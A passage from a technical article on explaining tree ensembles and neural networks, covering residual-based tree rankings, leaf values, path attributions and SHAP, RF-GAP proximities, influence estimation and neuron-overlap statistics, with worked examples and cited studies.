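$$F^t(x) = F^{t-1}(x) + \alpha\,h^t(x)$$

Here $F^{t-1}$ is the prediction so far, $h^t$ is the new tree and $\alpha$ is the learning rate, which scales down each tree's output. When training minimises squared error, it fits the new tree to the remaining error, $y - F^{t-1}(x)$, instead of the true value $y$.

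Let the true value again be 10, with a starting prediction of 6 and a learning rate of 0.5, and let each tree fit what remains exactly:

| Tree | Residual before | Tree's output | Amount added | Prediction after | Residual after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 9.5 | 0.5 |

If the analyst ranks the trees by the residual after each step, tree 3 comes first, although it contributes least, a quarter as much as tree 1. Its residual is low mostly because the two trees before it had already reduced the error. A fourth tree would leave 0.25 and rank first instead. After $t$ trees the residual is $4 \times 0.5^t$, so this ranking lists the trees in reverse order of training, and it would do the same for any other customer whom the trees fitted in this way.

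Two other readings of "residual" are possible. Subtracting each tree's own output from the true value gives 6, 8 and 9. This ranks tree 1 first, but the comparison is a poor one because tree 2 was not trained to output 10. Subtracting each tree's output from the value it was trained to fit gives zero for all three trees. The definition in the 2017 article does not specify which reading to use, and for this customer the three readings produce two opposite rankings and a tie.

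A better way to measure a boosted tree's contribution to accuracy is by how much it reduces the absolute residual. Here the reductions are 2, 1 and 0.5, the same as the amounts added. In a real ensemble the two would differ, because each leaf gives the same output to every observation that reaches it. For some observations this output has the wrong sign or overshoots, and the tree increases their error.

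The steep fall in contributions is not peculiar to the invented example. Rashmi and Gilad-Bachrach (2015), in *DART*, measured the average contribution of each tree in a boosted ensemble that predicted a number from CT scans. With a learning rate of 0.1, the 100th tree contributed about four orders of magnitude less than the first. Without any scaling down, the difference was about 15 orders of magnitude. (DART, their remedy, leaves out random trees during training so that later ones have more to do.)

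However, averages don't show how unevenly the late trees contribute. Rashmi and Gilad-Bachrach found that these trees change the predictions for only a few observations and add almost nothing for the rest. An analyst would probably hope to find a late tree that makes a large correction for one unusual kind of customer. But the first tree contributes a great deal to every customer's prediction. Without scaling, adding a constant to every true value in the training data would change only that tree. Ranking by raw contribution would therefore tend to put it first for every customer, much as neuron A came first for both groups.

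Boosting has a similar problem with training data. Prokhorenkova and colleagues showed that the residuals of training observations follow a different distribution from those of new ones, because the model that produces the residuals has already used those observations' true values. For an ensemble of two trees with one split each, they proved that the shift in the first tree's predictions is inversely proportional to the number of observations.

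Leaving observations out of single trees doesn't solve the problem, because even if tree 50 was not trained on a customer, it fits errors left by trees that were. CatBoost can use "ordered boosting", which calculates each observation's residual during training with a model that has not used that observation. For an ensemble already trained in the ordinary way, held-out data are the safest choice.

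### Residuals compared with activations

Calculating a residual requires the true answer, so the analyst can't use residuals to explain a decision about a customer on the day the model makes it. A bank, for example, may not learn the truth about a suspicious payment until weeks later.

Changing the true value alone can also change the ranking. Suppose the true value in the forest example is corrected to 14. Tree 1 now has a residual of 3.9 and tree 2 has a residual of zero, so a different tree is "most strongly excited". But the observation still reaches the same leaf in every tree, and the prediction is still 10.22. A neuron's activation in a trained network doesn't depend on the label, so correcting the label wouldn't change it.

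A high residual also differs from a low activation. A neuron that outputs zero passes nothing on to the next layer, but tree 3 missed by 4 and its prediction still counted for a fifth of the average. The closest equivalent of a low-residual tree would be an accurate network in an ensemble of networks, because both give complete predictions that the analyst can compare with the truth. The analyst has no correct answer to compare with a single neuron's output.

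Biau, Scornet and Welbl (2016), in *Neural Random Forests*, rewrote a regression tree as a neural network with identical predictions, so a tree's neurons can be specified exactly. If the tree has $K$ leaves, the first layer has $K - 1$ neurons, one for each branching point, and each outputs +1 or −1 depending on which side of the threshold the observation falls. The second layer has one neuron per leaf, which outputs +1 if the observation reaches that leaf and −1 otherwise. The output layer recovers the value of the leaf reached by weighting each neuron's output by half its leaf's value and adding a constant.

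Every neuron in this network has an activation of the same magnitude, so ranking by magnitude is impossible. The second layer shows only which leaf the observation reached, and it reaches exactly one in every tree. The value in that leaf differs from tree to tree, but the network stores it in an outgoing weight. Residuals appear nowhere in the translation. A tree's residual measures local accuracy, and it would be clearer to call it "local accuracy" when using it to find which trees predict well for a certain kind of customer.

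### Leaf values

The leaf value is the most direct alternative, because it determines what the tree adds to the prediction. As with neurons, the analyst should subtract the tree's average output on reference data, $\mu_t$. The contribution of tree $t$ is then

$$c_t(x) = \frac{h_t(x) - \mu_t}{T} \quad \text{in a forest}, \qquad c_t(x) = \alpha\,\bigl(h^t(x) - \mu_t\bigr) \quad \text{in boosting}$$

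If each of the five trees in the forest example predicts 8 on average, tree 2 raises the prediction by 1.2, tree 1 raises it by 0.42, and tree 3 lowers it by 0.4. The five contributions add up to 2.22, the difference between this customer's prediction of 10.22 and the average of 8. The calculation doesn't use the true value, so the analyst can do it for a new customer right away.

Leaf value measures a tree's influence on the prediction, but not whether that influence was right. Tree 2 has the highest score here and is badly wrong. The score also doesn't reflect the path the observation took to its leaf. One tree might have the value 14 in two leaves, one for new accounts with purchases abroad and the other for old accounts with a recent change of address, so two customers could receive the same score from that tree for unrelated reasons. In ensembles where trees vote, leaf values also tie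 as often as residuals do.

### Changes along the decision path

To see how an observation reached its leaf, the analyst can follow how the prediction changes along the path. Each branching point has an average outcome, taken over the training observations that pass through it, and each step down the tree raises or lowers that average. Saabas's method, implemented in the treeinterpreter package, credits each change to the variable tested at the branching point.

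*From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees* (Loecher, 2020) reproduces an example in which a tree predicts house prices. The overall average is 22.60. For one observation, the test on the number of rooms lowers the prediction by 2.64, the test on the share of lower-status residents by 5.04, and the test on air pollution by 1.96, which leaves a prediction of about 12.95. The result is a ranking of variables or branching points, which an analyst can average over the trees to get one for the whole forest.

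The order of the tests distorts these scores. For example, suppose a model outputs 80 for patients with both fever and a cough and 0 for everyone else. If all four combinations of symptoms are equally common, the average output is 20. If the tree tests fever first, the average rises to 40 for patients with fever, then to 80 for those who also cough. Fever gets a score of 20 and cough gets 40, although the output depends equally on both. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) shows that, in "and" rules like this generally, branching points near the top of the tree get much less credit than those near the leaves.

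The scores can even move in the wrong direction. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) compares the fever-and-cough model with one that relies more on cough, and the path method scores fever above cough in the second model. Both papers recommend SHAP values, which average a variable's effect over all the orders in which the variables could be added. In the first model, fever and cough each get 30.

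Path scores also have a training-data problem. Loecher trained a forest of 100 trees to predict who survived the sinking of the Titanic from age, sex, ticket class and passenger ID number. The ID number has no bearing on survival, but the path method gave it a sizeable importance both before and after he shuffled the numbers at random. SHAP values had the same fault, and computing them on out-of-bag data did not fix it by itself. The false importance disappeared only when he also multiplied each out-of-bag value by the true outcome before averaging, so the fix again requires knowing the true outcome.

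### Shared leaves

The last alternative compares observations with each other. Rhodes, Cutler and Moon (2022) credit Breiman with the original definition of proximity, the proportion of trees in which two observations reach the same leaf, in *Geometry- and Accuracy-Preserving Random Forest Proximities*. A tree gives the same prediction to two customers in the same leaf, so proximity measures how often the forest treats them as interchangeable. It bears more directly than any residual on the claim that a model handles similar records in similar ways. *Case-based Explainability for Random Forest* (2024) uses proximities to explain a prediction by pointing to similar cases.

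Training data distort proximities too. Rhodes and colleagues point out that a tree with pure leaves always separates any two training observations of different classes. Good and fraudulent customers would therefore look more distinct than the forest can really make them. One remedy is to count only the trees for which both observations are out-of-bag, but in a forest of 500 that leaves about 68 trees for each pair.

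Rhodes and colleagues propose a different measure. It uses every tree for which observation $i$ is out-of-bag, a set they call $S_i$, and looks at which training observations share its leaf:

$$p(i,j) = \frac{1}{|S_i|}\sum_{t \in S_i} \frac{I\bigl(j \in J_i(t)\bigr)}{|J_i(t)|}$$

$J_i(t)$ is the set of training observations in that leaf of tree $t$, and $I$ is 1 if $j$ is among them and 0 otherwise. Suppose a customer is out-of-bag in two trees. In the first, the leaf holds two training customers, with true values of 8 and 12, and in the second it holds only the customer with 12. The new customer's proximity is 0.25 to the customer with 8 and 0.75 to the customer with 12. Weighting the true values by these proximities gives 0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 12 = 11, which is also the average of the two trees' predictions, 10 and 12. They proved that these two values are always equal, so the proximities show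 exactly which past customers a prediction comes from and how much each one contributes.

An analyst can calculate proximities without knowing the customer's true answer. Proximities don't show why two customers share a leaf, so the analyst has to go back to the decision path to find out. Two leaves can hold the same value, so customers with a low proximity may still get the same prediction from the forest.

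## What experiments on tree ensembles have found

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether low-residual trees work as an explanation. Such a test could give one group of analysts the trees with the lowest residuals on a customer and another group randomly chosen trees, then compare how well each group predicts the forest's decisions on similar customers. The closest work on explanation is *Conclusive Local Interpretation Rules for Random Forests* (2021), which builds a rule for a single prediction from only some of the forest's trees. It replaces each omitted tree's prediction with the lowest or highest value that tree can give, whichever is further from the actual prediction, and calculates how far the forest's prediction could move. This measures error against the forest's original prediction rather than the true outcome, so the rule can include a tree that is wrong about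 the customer.

Researchers have tested several of the ideas behind the method for other purposes, such as making forests more accurate.

### Trees that are accurate on similar observations

If a low residual shows that a tree suits a certain kind of customer, trees that predicted similar past customers well should also predict the next one well. Dynamic ensemble selection relies on this assumption. *FedDES* (2026) explains that models differ in competence across regions of the data, so the method chooses or weights them separately for each new observation. It usually measures their competence on the observation's nearest neighbours in a dataset set aside for this purpose.

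*K-Nearest Oracles Borderline Dynamic Classifier Ensemble Selection* (2018) describes KNORA-Eliminate, a standard rule for choosing trees. The software finds the new customer's nearest neighbours and keeps only the trees that classify all of them correctly. If no tree does, it drops the furthest neighbour and tries again. If it runs out of neighbours, it keeps every tree that was as accurate as the best one on the original neighbourhood. This amounts to choosing trees with zero residuals on a group, but it uses the neighbours' true answers, not the new customer's.

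Robnik-Sikonja (2004), in *Improving Random Forests*, replaced the forest's equal vote with one weighted by how well each tree had done on the most similar observations, and reported highly significant improvements on several datasets. Tsymbal, Pechenizkiy and Cunningham (2006), in *Dynamic Integration with Random Forests*, followed this up on 27 datasets. They gave tree $t$ the weight

$$w_t(x) = \frac{\sum_{j \in N_t(x)} \sigma(x, x_j)\, m_t(x_j)}{\sum_{j \in N_t(x)} \sigma(x, x_j)}$$

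where $N_t(x)$ contains the neighbours of $x$ that are out-of-bag for the tree, $m_t$ is 1 if the tree classifies a neighbour correctly and −1 if it doesn't, and $\sigma$ measures similarity. In the version that worked best, $\sigma$ was the cube of the proportion of trees in which the two observations share a leaf. Suppose a tree is right about a neighbour with a proportion of 0.8 and wrong about one with 0.5. Its weight is (0.512 − 0.125) / (0.512 + 0.125), or about 0.61.

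On 12 of the 27 datasets, at least one version of the method was significantly more accurate than the equal vote. That is a lenient standard, because the design allowed up to 192 combinations of voting rule, similarity measure, neighbourhood size and forest size. On those 12 datasets, the best version averaged 86.6% accuracy with 100 trees, against 84.6% for the equal vote. More than half of the total gain came from two artificial datasets, in which the answer depends on whether the sum of two or three variables is odd or even, and ten other variables are irrelevant. On the two-variable dataset, the best single tree was right 99.9% of the time, so some of the gain there probably came from trees that were better everywhere rather than trees that suited a particular neighbourhood.

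Choosing only the tree with the best local record significantly reduced accuracy on most datasets and improved it on only two, both artificial. Tsymbal and colleagues attributed the loss to variance, the part of the error that comes from predictions changing with the training sample. By one standard calculation, average variance over nine datasets rose from 0.063 to 0.156, and the rest of the error did not fall to compensate. An analyst who shows only the tree that responds most strongly to a customer is therefore often showing one that ranked first by chance.

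In *Decision-Path Patterns as Tree Reliability Signals*, Park (2026) judged trees differently, by looking at which class was in the majority at each branching point on an observation's path, and found a smaller average gain. Across 36 two-class datasets, trees whose majority class never changed along the path were right 91.7% of the time, compared with 41.1% for trees whose majority class changed only near the end.

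Most of this difference had other causes. When Park compared only cases where the forest gave similar support to the tree's chosen class, the gap between the best and worst patterns shrank to between 1.9 and 4.1 percentage points. The patterns also differed in which class they predicted. About 20.6 million of the paths without a change ended in the majority class and 23,000 in the minority class, because a tree usually needs several splits to isolate rare cases. In fraud data, an analyst who trusted only the trees whose paths had no change would mostly choose trees that classify customers as good.

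After allowing for both factors, Park still found some difference in reliability. Weighting the trees accordingly raised accuracy by an average of 0.26 percentage points. On seven datasets where the forest's out-of-bag results pointed to a larger benefit, the gain averaged 0.99 points.

Agreement with the rest of the forest mattered much more. Trees with steady paths were right 6.4% of the time when the forest gave their chosen class a probability below 0.2, and 95.9% of the time when that probability was at least 0.8. So for most easy customers, the low-residual trees are the ones that voted with the majority, and an analyst learns little from listing them beyond the forest's prediction.

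### Similar observations and shared leaves

Tsymbal and colleagues also compared finding a customer's neighbours by shared leaves with finding them by ordinary distance across the input variables. Shared leaves did slightly better, with an average accuracy of 86.6% against 86.4%. The difference was clearer in the margin, the share of the vote for the right class minus the largest share for any other, which averaged 0.480 against 0.461. The two measures can disagree. For example, two customers with nearly identical records may rarely share a leaf if they lie on opposite sides of a boundary between classes.

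The proximity measure that Rhodes and colleagues proposed, which compares an out-of-bag observation with the training observations in its leaves, is called RF-GAP. *The Generalized Proximity Forest* (2025) gives a later form of the formula, which allows for a bootstrap sample containing the same observation several times:

$$p(i,j) = \frac{1}{|S_i|}\sum_{t \in S_i} \frac{I\bigl(j \in J_i(t)\bigr)\, c_j(t)}{|M_i(t)|}$$

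The formula differs from the original only in $c_j(t)$, the number of times the sample for tree $t$ includes $j$, and $|M_i(t)|, the size of the leaf with repeats counted. Suppose a leaf holds two customers with true values of 8 and 12, and the sample includes the first once and the second twice. The leaf predicts (8 + 12 + 12) / 3, or 10.67. Weights of one-third and two-thirds reproduce this prediction, whereas equal weights would give 10. The proximities match the forest's predictions exactly only if they count repeats. The 2025 paper also describes earlier work that extended the measure to forests that classify time series.

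Rhodes and colleagues tested how closely proximities reproduce a forest's error rate on 19 datasets, by predicting each observation from the proximity-weighted labels of the others. On training data, the error rate with RF-GAP was always within 0.8 percentage points of the forest's out-of-bag error, and random tie-breaking explained the differences. Breiman's original proximities usually gave error rates much too low. On Sonar, a dataset of 208 observations in two classes, their error rate differed by 14.5 points from the forest's 16.9%.

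When Rhodes and colleagues mapped the Sonar data using the original proximities, a straight line could almost separate the two classes, although the forest misclassified about one observation in six. On the RF-GAP map, the misclassified observations lay mostly between the two groups or inside the wrong one. This difference matters to anyone who uses shared leaves to argue that a model handles two classes differently.

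RF-GAP's agreement with the forest follows from a proof, so using RF-GAP for another task is a better test of whether observations that share leaves are really similar. Rhodes and colleagues deleted values from several datasets at random, filled the gaps with rough guesses, trained a forest, and replaced each guess with a proximity-weighted average of the known values. RF-GAP gave the most accurate replacements on every dataset when up to half of the values were missing, and on 69% of the datasets when three-quarters were missing. Customers who share leaves by this measure therefore tend to resemble each other even in details that the forest never saw. But the study compared RF-GAP only with other kinds of proximity, so the result doesn't show how much better shared leaves are than ordinary distance.

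Even with exact proximities, a prediction can depend on more training examples than a person can take in, as Boström (2023) found in *Example-Based Explanations of Random Forest Predictions*. Predicting from only the examples with the largest weights greatly shortened the list and maintained or improved accuracy. But this changes how the forest makes predictions, so the short list explains the modified forest exactly and the original only approximately.

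### Influential training examples in boosted trees

RF-GAP does not carry over directly to boosting, where each leaf holds a correction to earlier trees rather than an average of true values. Brophy, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees*, tested whether shared leaves can still identify the training examples that matter most to a prediction. Their method, BoostIn, goes through the trees in order and gives a training example a score only where it shares a leaf with the target observation. If training minimises half the squared error with no further penalties, the score for training example $i$ and target $e$ comes to

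$$B(i,e) = \sum_{t\,:\,\text{same leaf}} \alpha\,\bigl(y_e - F^t(x_e)\bigr)\,\frac{r_i^t - \bar r^t}{m_t}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $r_i^t$ is the example's residual before tree $t$, $\bar r^t$ is the average residual in the leaf, and $m_t$ is the number of training examples there. Suppose the ensemble's prediction for the target is still 4 too low, and the example has a residual of 3 in a leaf with ten training examples and an average residual of 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, this tree adds 0.1 × 4 × (3 − 1) / 10 = 0.08 to the score. The score is positive because the example raises the leaf's value, which brings the prediction closer to the target's true value. The calculation uses that true value, so it has the same drawback as a residual.

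Brophy and colleagues compared eight methods for ranking training examples by their influence on predictions, using 22 datasets and four boosting programs. For each of 100 test observations, they removed the training examples that a method ranked highest, up to 2% of the data, retrained the ensemble, and measured how much worse it predicted that observation. On average, predictions worsened slightly more with the BoostIn method's rankings than with any other method's. In another experiment, they ranked examples by their influence on a sample of observations and removed up to half of the training data. Removing the examples that BoostIn ranked highest increased the error 2.2 times as much as removing random examples.

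A simpler method, TreeSim, only adds up shared leaves, giving more weight to small ones. It treats examples with the same label as helpful and the rest as harmful. TreeSim ranked above BoostIn when the researchers changed the labels of influential examples instead of removing them, so shared leaves alone carry much of the information about which examples matter.

Retraining the ensemble without each example in turn did only slightly better than random at choosing groups of examples to remove, even though it measures the effect of each single removal exactly. It did find the most influential example, but removing the top two examples on its list had less effect, on average, than removing only the first. Removing one example can change the trees' branching points and therefore which observations share leaves, so the effect of removing several examples together isn't the sum of their separate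 effects. BoostIn doesn't account for these changes, which makes it worse at predicting the effect of one removal but better at finding a group of examples that jointly support a prediction.

### Interactions along decision paths

Hall and colleagues suggest that different groups exciting the same parts of a model can reveal interactions. In a forest, every customer passes through every tree, so two groups using the same tree doesn't reveal an interaction. Low residuals for both groups don't show which variables the tree combined, but its decision paths do, because they list the variables tested before each prediction.

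Basu, Kumbier and colleagues (2017), in *iterative Random Forests to discover predictive and stable high-order interactions*, search these paths for variables that repeatedly occur together. Their procedure has three stages:

1. Train an ordinary forest and measure each variable's importance. Then train another forest in which more important variables are more likely to be candidates at each branching point, and repeat several times. Important variables come to dominate the early splits, and variables that matter only in combination with them get a better chance of appearing further down.
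2. In the last forest, list the variables tested on each path that ends in the class of interest. Pick a path at random, keep only the variables that it shares with a second random path, then with a third, and so on. Repeat this from many starting points and collect the combinations that survive.
3. Repeat the search on 10 to 30 new bootstrap samples of the data. A combination's stability score is the proportion of samples in which it survives.

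In fraud data, one path might test purchases abroad, account age and time of day, and another might test purchases abroad, account age and amount. Their intersection is purchases abroad and account age. If this pair is found in 18 of 20 bootstrap samples, its stability score is 0.9.

Basu and colleagues tested the procedure on data simulated from known rules, which they built from "and", "or" and "exclusive or". The data had up to 2,500 variables, and in some simulations they swapped as many as 30% of the labels. In many settings, the most stable combination was the complete rule, with up to eight variables. The same search on an ordinary forest rarely found combinations of more than two.

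They then predicted which of 7,809 stretches of fruit-fly DNA were active as enhancers, which help switch genes on in the embryo. They based the predictions on how strongly various proteins bound to each stretch. Of the protein pairs with stability scores above 0.5, 80% were already known to interact physically. This is encouraging, but the proteins belong to a very well-studied system, so many of the other pairs may also have been known to interact.

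The combination of Krüppel, Giant and Zelda is better evidence, because Basu and colleagues checked it on data not used in training. Fewer than 10% of the stretches were active where Krüppel binding was below its median, however strongly the other two proteins bound. As many as 60% were active where Krüppel binding was above its median and the other two also bound strongly. In a second dataset, on how human cells splice RNA, the procedure found one combination of six variables, out of more than 100 billion possible, in half of the bootstrap samples, and two of its five-variable subsets in every sample.

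Sharing a path still doesn't prove that variables interact. If two variables each raise the risk of fraud by a fixed amount, regardless of the other, a good tree has to test both, often on the same path. Basu and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure does not distinguish additive effects from real interactions. Analysts can distinguish them as in the check on the three proteins, by comparing the effect of one variable at low and high values of another on new data. The procedure also doesn't link a combination to particular observations, so an analyst studying one customer would still need to check whether the combination applies to them.

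### Leaves as codes for a network's activations

*YASENN* (Zharov, Korzhenkov and colleagues, 2018) uses trees to summarise what happens inside a neural network. It trains one small tree for each layer except the last. The first tree takes the observation itself as input, and each later tree takes the activations of the next layer. As in boosting, each tree fits what the earlier ones left unexplained, but the target is the network's raw output instead of the true answer. An analyst can therefore compute the residuals for a new customer right away, but they measure how closely the trees match the network, not whether the network is right.

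Each observation reaches one leaf in each tree, and the list of those leaf numbers is its code. Observations with the same code form a group. The analyst then trains a simple model to tell one group from the rest and checks which input variables that model uses.

Three trees produced 16 codes for a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative. Zharov and colleagues picked two codes for which the trees predicted a positive review with near certainty. Reviews with one code typically contained words of praise, while those with the other merely lacked negative words. This resembles the pattern in the 2017 drawing, except that both groups received the same prediction. Zharov and colleagues thought the network's decisions were less trustworthy for the second group, because a review without negative words need not be favourable.

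Another experiment looked at handwritten digits that a network had misclassified. One code collected images that looked like both a 4 and a 9. The network gave one of these images a 0.44 probability of being a 9 and a 0.42 probability of being a 4.

These demonstrations used small networks, and Zharov and colleagues did not compare the explanations with those of any other method. Observations with the same code can also be quite different. When they applied the method to points on a plane, some codes covered several separate regions. Each added tree multiplies the number of possible codes, so they kept the trees very shallow. In the film-review example, the trees for the input and the first layer had one split each, and the tree for the second layer had at most three. A review's code therefore depended on one word and at most four of the network's 550 hidden neurons. The trees split on neurons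 that helped to predict the network's output, so a neuron with a very large activation could be missing from the code.

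## What is seen when groups of observations are traced to neurons

The 2017 drawing of a good and a fraudulent customer was idealized, but researchers have since made the same kind of comparison in trained networks, mostly with text or photographs instead of customer records. They have learned a good deal about what these networks respond to, but it is harder to show that different kinds of observation activate different parts of a network, because any two observations may activate different neurons by chance.

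### Groups and neurons in one table

*ActiVis* (Kahng, Andrews and colleagues, 2017) describes a tool developed with more than 15 engineers, researchers and data scientists at Facebook. For a chosen layer, the tool draws a table with a column for each neuron and a row for each observation or group of observations. Darker circles mark stronger activations, and a group's row shows its average activations. Users can define a group by true class, predicted class, a word in the text or a condition such as age over 20.

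The demonstration uses 5,500 questions in six classes, such as places, numbers and descriptions. An imaginary user, Susan, looks at the last hidden layer of a network that classifies them. The rows for the six classes look clearly different, yet the network misclassifies many number questions as requests for a description. Many of the misclassified questions begin with "What is", as in "What is the diameter of a golf ball?" Susan groups all the "What is" questions and finds no pattern in the group's row, which suggests to her that the network doesn't yet distinguish their purposes.

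Averaging could also explain the blur. The "What is" questions include several classes, and averaging rows with different patterns can produce a blur even if the network separates the classes perfectly. Splitting the questions by true class would show which explanation is right. The distinct rows for the six classes are also weak evidence, because the network computes its output from the last hidden layer, so observations with different outputs must differ somewhere in that layer.

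Kahng and colleagues also watched three Facebook employees each use the tool for an hour on their own text classifiers. One of them, a data scientist they call Carol, noticed that some texts with very different content produced surprisingly similar activations, and that some neurons never fired. She decided to change some training settings, though a single session could not show whether that helped. A classifier should treat two very different texts alike if they belong to the same class, so similar activations aren't necessarily a fault.

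Kahng and colleagues considered adding each neuron's variance and distribution to the table, but some researchers warned that this could mislead, because summaries of single neurons can miss patterns that involve many neurons. For example, two neurons might both fire for half of one group and neither fire for the other half, while in a second group one fires for half the observations and the other fires for the rest. Each neuron has the same average and variance in both groups. The team instead added a map that places observations with similar activations close together. On Susan's map the six classes were not clearly separated, so the averages had made them look more distinct than the individual questions were.

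*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that displays a table with one row per feature instead of one per group. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to express a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a very large set, and each direction is a feature. Each row gives the classifier's error rate on the texts that activate the feature, so an analyst can start with the features that have the highest error rates. Only five doctoral students have tried the tool, in a pilot study.

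### Counts over whole image classes

A few extreme observations can make an average high. In *SUMMIT*, Hohman, Park and colleagues (2019) counted observations instead. They used the image classifier InceptionV1 and the 1.2 million photographs in the ImageNet dataset, which has 1,000 classes. For each photograph and each of nine layers, they took each channel's maximum activation over all positions and divided it by the sum of these maxima in the layer to get the channel's share. They then recorded channels from the strongest down, as long as their combined share stayed within 3%. If the four strongest channels had shares of 1.4%, 1.0%, 0.5% and 0.4%, they would record the first three. A channel's score for a class is the number of photographs in that class for which they recorded it.

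They also estimated which channels in one layer most influence each channel in the next, and combined the two results into a graph for each class. The graph for the tench, a fish, begins with channels that respond to fingers, hands and people. Channels for fish bodies and scales first appear in a middle layer, and none respond to a fish's eyes, face or fins. Most of the tench photographs show a person holding the fish. People rarely hold lionfish, which have venomous spines, and the lionfish graph has channels for stripes and quills but none for people.

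Hohman and colleagues conclude that the network uses its people detectors to recognise a tench. The counts don't establish this, because a network that detects hands will respond to them in any photograph, whether or not they affect the classification. The influence estimates make the conclusion more plausible, but they measure influence between neighbouring layers, not on the final answer. A direct test would be to show the network photographs of tench without hands, or with the hands covered, and measure how often it still classifies them correctly.

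Whether two classes share channels also depends on the layer. Black bears and brown bears share many channels in the middle layers, but later layers have separate channels for black and brown fur and for the bears' different faces. The horse-cart class most resembles machines such as harvesters and snowploughs in the early layers, animals such as bison and oxen in the middle layers, and machines again in the final layers. An analyst who examined only one layer could therefore find that horse carts and oxen use the same parts of the network or different parts, depending on the layer chosen.

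Five channels in the two earliest layers, including one that responded to the frame of the image, ranked high for every class. Like neuron A in the fraud example, they ranked high because the procedure compares raw activations. Hohman and colleagues removed these five channels and repeated the analysis. Standardising each channel first would also have reduced the scores of channels whose activations are high for most classes but not all.

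### How much overlap to expect by chance

To test whether different records use different parts, an analyst can list the $k$ highest-scoring neurons for each observation and count how many appear on both lists. If the lists were random draws from $n$ neurons, each neuron on the first would have a chance of $k/n$ of being on the second, so the expected overlap is

$$k \cdot \frac{k}{n} = \frac{k^2}{n}$$

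For the top 3 of 100 neurons, this is 0.09. The chance that the two lists have nothing in common is

$$\frac{97}{100} \cdot \frac{96}{99} \cdot \frac{95}{98} \approx 0.91$$

In a layer of 100 neurons, two random lists would have no neuron in common about nine times out of ten, just like the lists for the two customers in the 2017 drawing. An analyst who found two lists with no overlap would therefore learn almost nothing about the network.

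The real chance level is usually higher than $k^2/n$, because some neurons reach the top more often than others. If neuron $j$ is on the list for a proportion $p_j$ of all observations, two unrelated observations share on average

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} p_j^2$$

neurons. This equals $k^2/n$ only when every $p_j$ is the same, and otherwise it is larger. Suppose neuron A is always in the top three and the other two places are spread evenly over the remaining 99 neurons. The expected overlap is then 1 + 4/99, or 1.04, more than eleven times as high as 0.09. A good and a fraudulent customer who share one neuron in this network are an ordinary pair, and their shared neuron does not point to an interaction.

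Comparing many pairs of customers takes account of this. If the network handles the two kinds of customer differently, two fraudulent customers should share more neurons than a fraudulent and a good one do, and so should two good ones. If the lists of neurons differ as much within each group as between groups, the network may respond differently to every individual. The pairs aren't independent, because each customer belongs to many of them, so the analyst can shuffle the labels "good" and "fraudulent" many times and check how often the shuffled groups give as large a difference as the real ones.

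Even a clear difference might have nothing to do with training. Customers with similar records produce similar weighted sums in a neuron whatever the weights are. If most fraudulent customers make many purchases per hour, a neuron that happens to have a large positive random weight on that variable will fire for most of them in a network that has learned nothing. The analyst should therefore repeat the comparison in untrained networks of the same design. Here are some invented results for the top 3 of 100 neurons:

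| Average number of shared neurons | Trained network | Untrained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Two good customers | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Two fraudulent customers | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| One of each | 0.4 | 0.3 |

In the trained network, customers in the same group share 1.7 neurons on average, 1.3 more than customers in different groups. But in the untrained networks the difference is already 0.8, which comes from the records themselves, so training accounts for the remaining 0.5.

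Members of one group can also differ considerably from each other. *Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis* (Formica, Zanenga and colleagues, 2026) builds on a method that trains a decision tree on a network's activations to predict whether an image has some property, such as showing the digit 1. Each path to a pure leaf becomes a rule, such as that one neuron's activation is at most 4.32 and another's is at most 1.94. On handwritten digits, these rules were right 99.6% of the time on average when they applied, but a typical rule covered only about 60% of the images with the property. The rest met other conditions, often on other neurons. Formica and colleagues found that combining several rules for the same property covered many more images with hardly any loss of precision.

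A short list of neurons from a few members of a group may therefore not describe the rest. But images of a 1 falling under different rules doesn't prove that the network has several separate ways of recognising a 1. A tree has to split at some threshold, so two images with activations of 4.31 and 4.33 can fall under different rules although the network treats them almost identically.

### A network that reads 19 numbers

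Most networks in these studies take images or text as input. In *Opening the black box of neural nets*, Roxlo and Reece (2018) studied a network whose input was more like a customer record, with 19 numbers describing a simulated particle collision. These were the momentum and direction of two leptons (electrons or muons) and two jets of particles, and the missing momentum that undetected particles carry away. The network had to distinguish collisions that produce stops, hypothetical partners of the top quark, from ordinary ones. In the simplest case, Roxlo and Reece trained it on about two million collisions with stops and eight million without.

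They first worked out which inputs matter to a neuron. They replaced one input with a value drawn from the data, measured how much the neuron's output $z$ changed, and averaged over many collisions:

$$AD_i = \frac{1}{\sigma_z}\,\mathrm{average}\,\bigl|z(\mathbf{x}) - z(\mathbf{x} \text{ with } x_i \text{ replaced})\bigr|$$

Here $\sigma_z$ is the standard deviation of the neuron's output. For one neuron in the second hidden layer, five inputs scored between 0.11 and 0.41, and the next highest scored 0.02. The five were the missing momentum and the momentum and direction of each lepton.

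Roxlo and Reece next looked for the values of these inputs that excite the neuron. They started from many random inputs and used gradient ascent on each to raise the activation until it reached a threshold. The resulting artificial collisions had high missing momentum and energetic leptons that pointed away from it. They turned clusters of such collisions into what they call "caveman" variables, which are sums of simple functions that are each non-zero only within one cluster. For this neuron, even a weighted sum of the five inputs reproduced the activations fairly well.

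The result was meaningful to physicists, who already had a sophisticated variable for this search. Calculating that variable requires considering every way to divide the missing momentum between two particles. The neuron's output was related to it, and the simple description suggested that much of the variable's power comes from large missing momentum with the leptons pointing in the opposite direction.

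Roxlo and Reece warn against relying on the simulated collisions with the highest activations, though these would have been easier to examine, because even a large dataset may contain too few of them to reveal what the network is selecting. A pattern among those few may also be only loosely correlated with the real criterion, as with the channel whose strongest images all show a dog with a tennis ball. Artificial inputs avoid such misleading patterns because values that don't matter to the neuron stay close to their random starting values.

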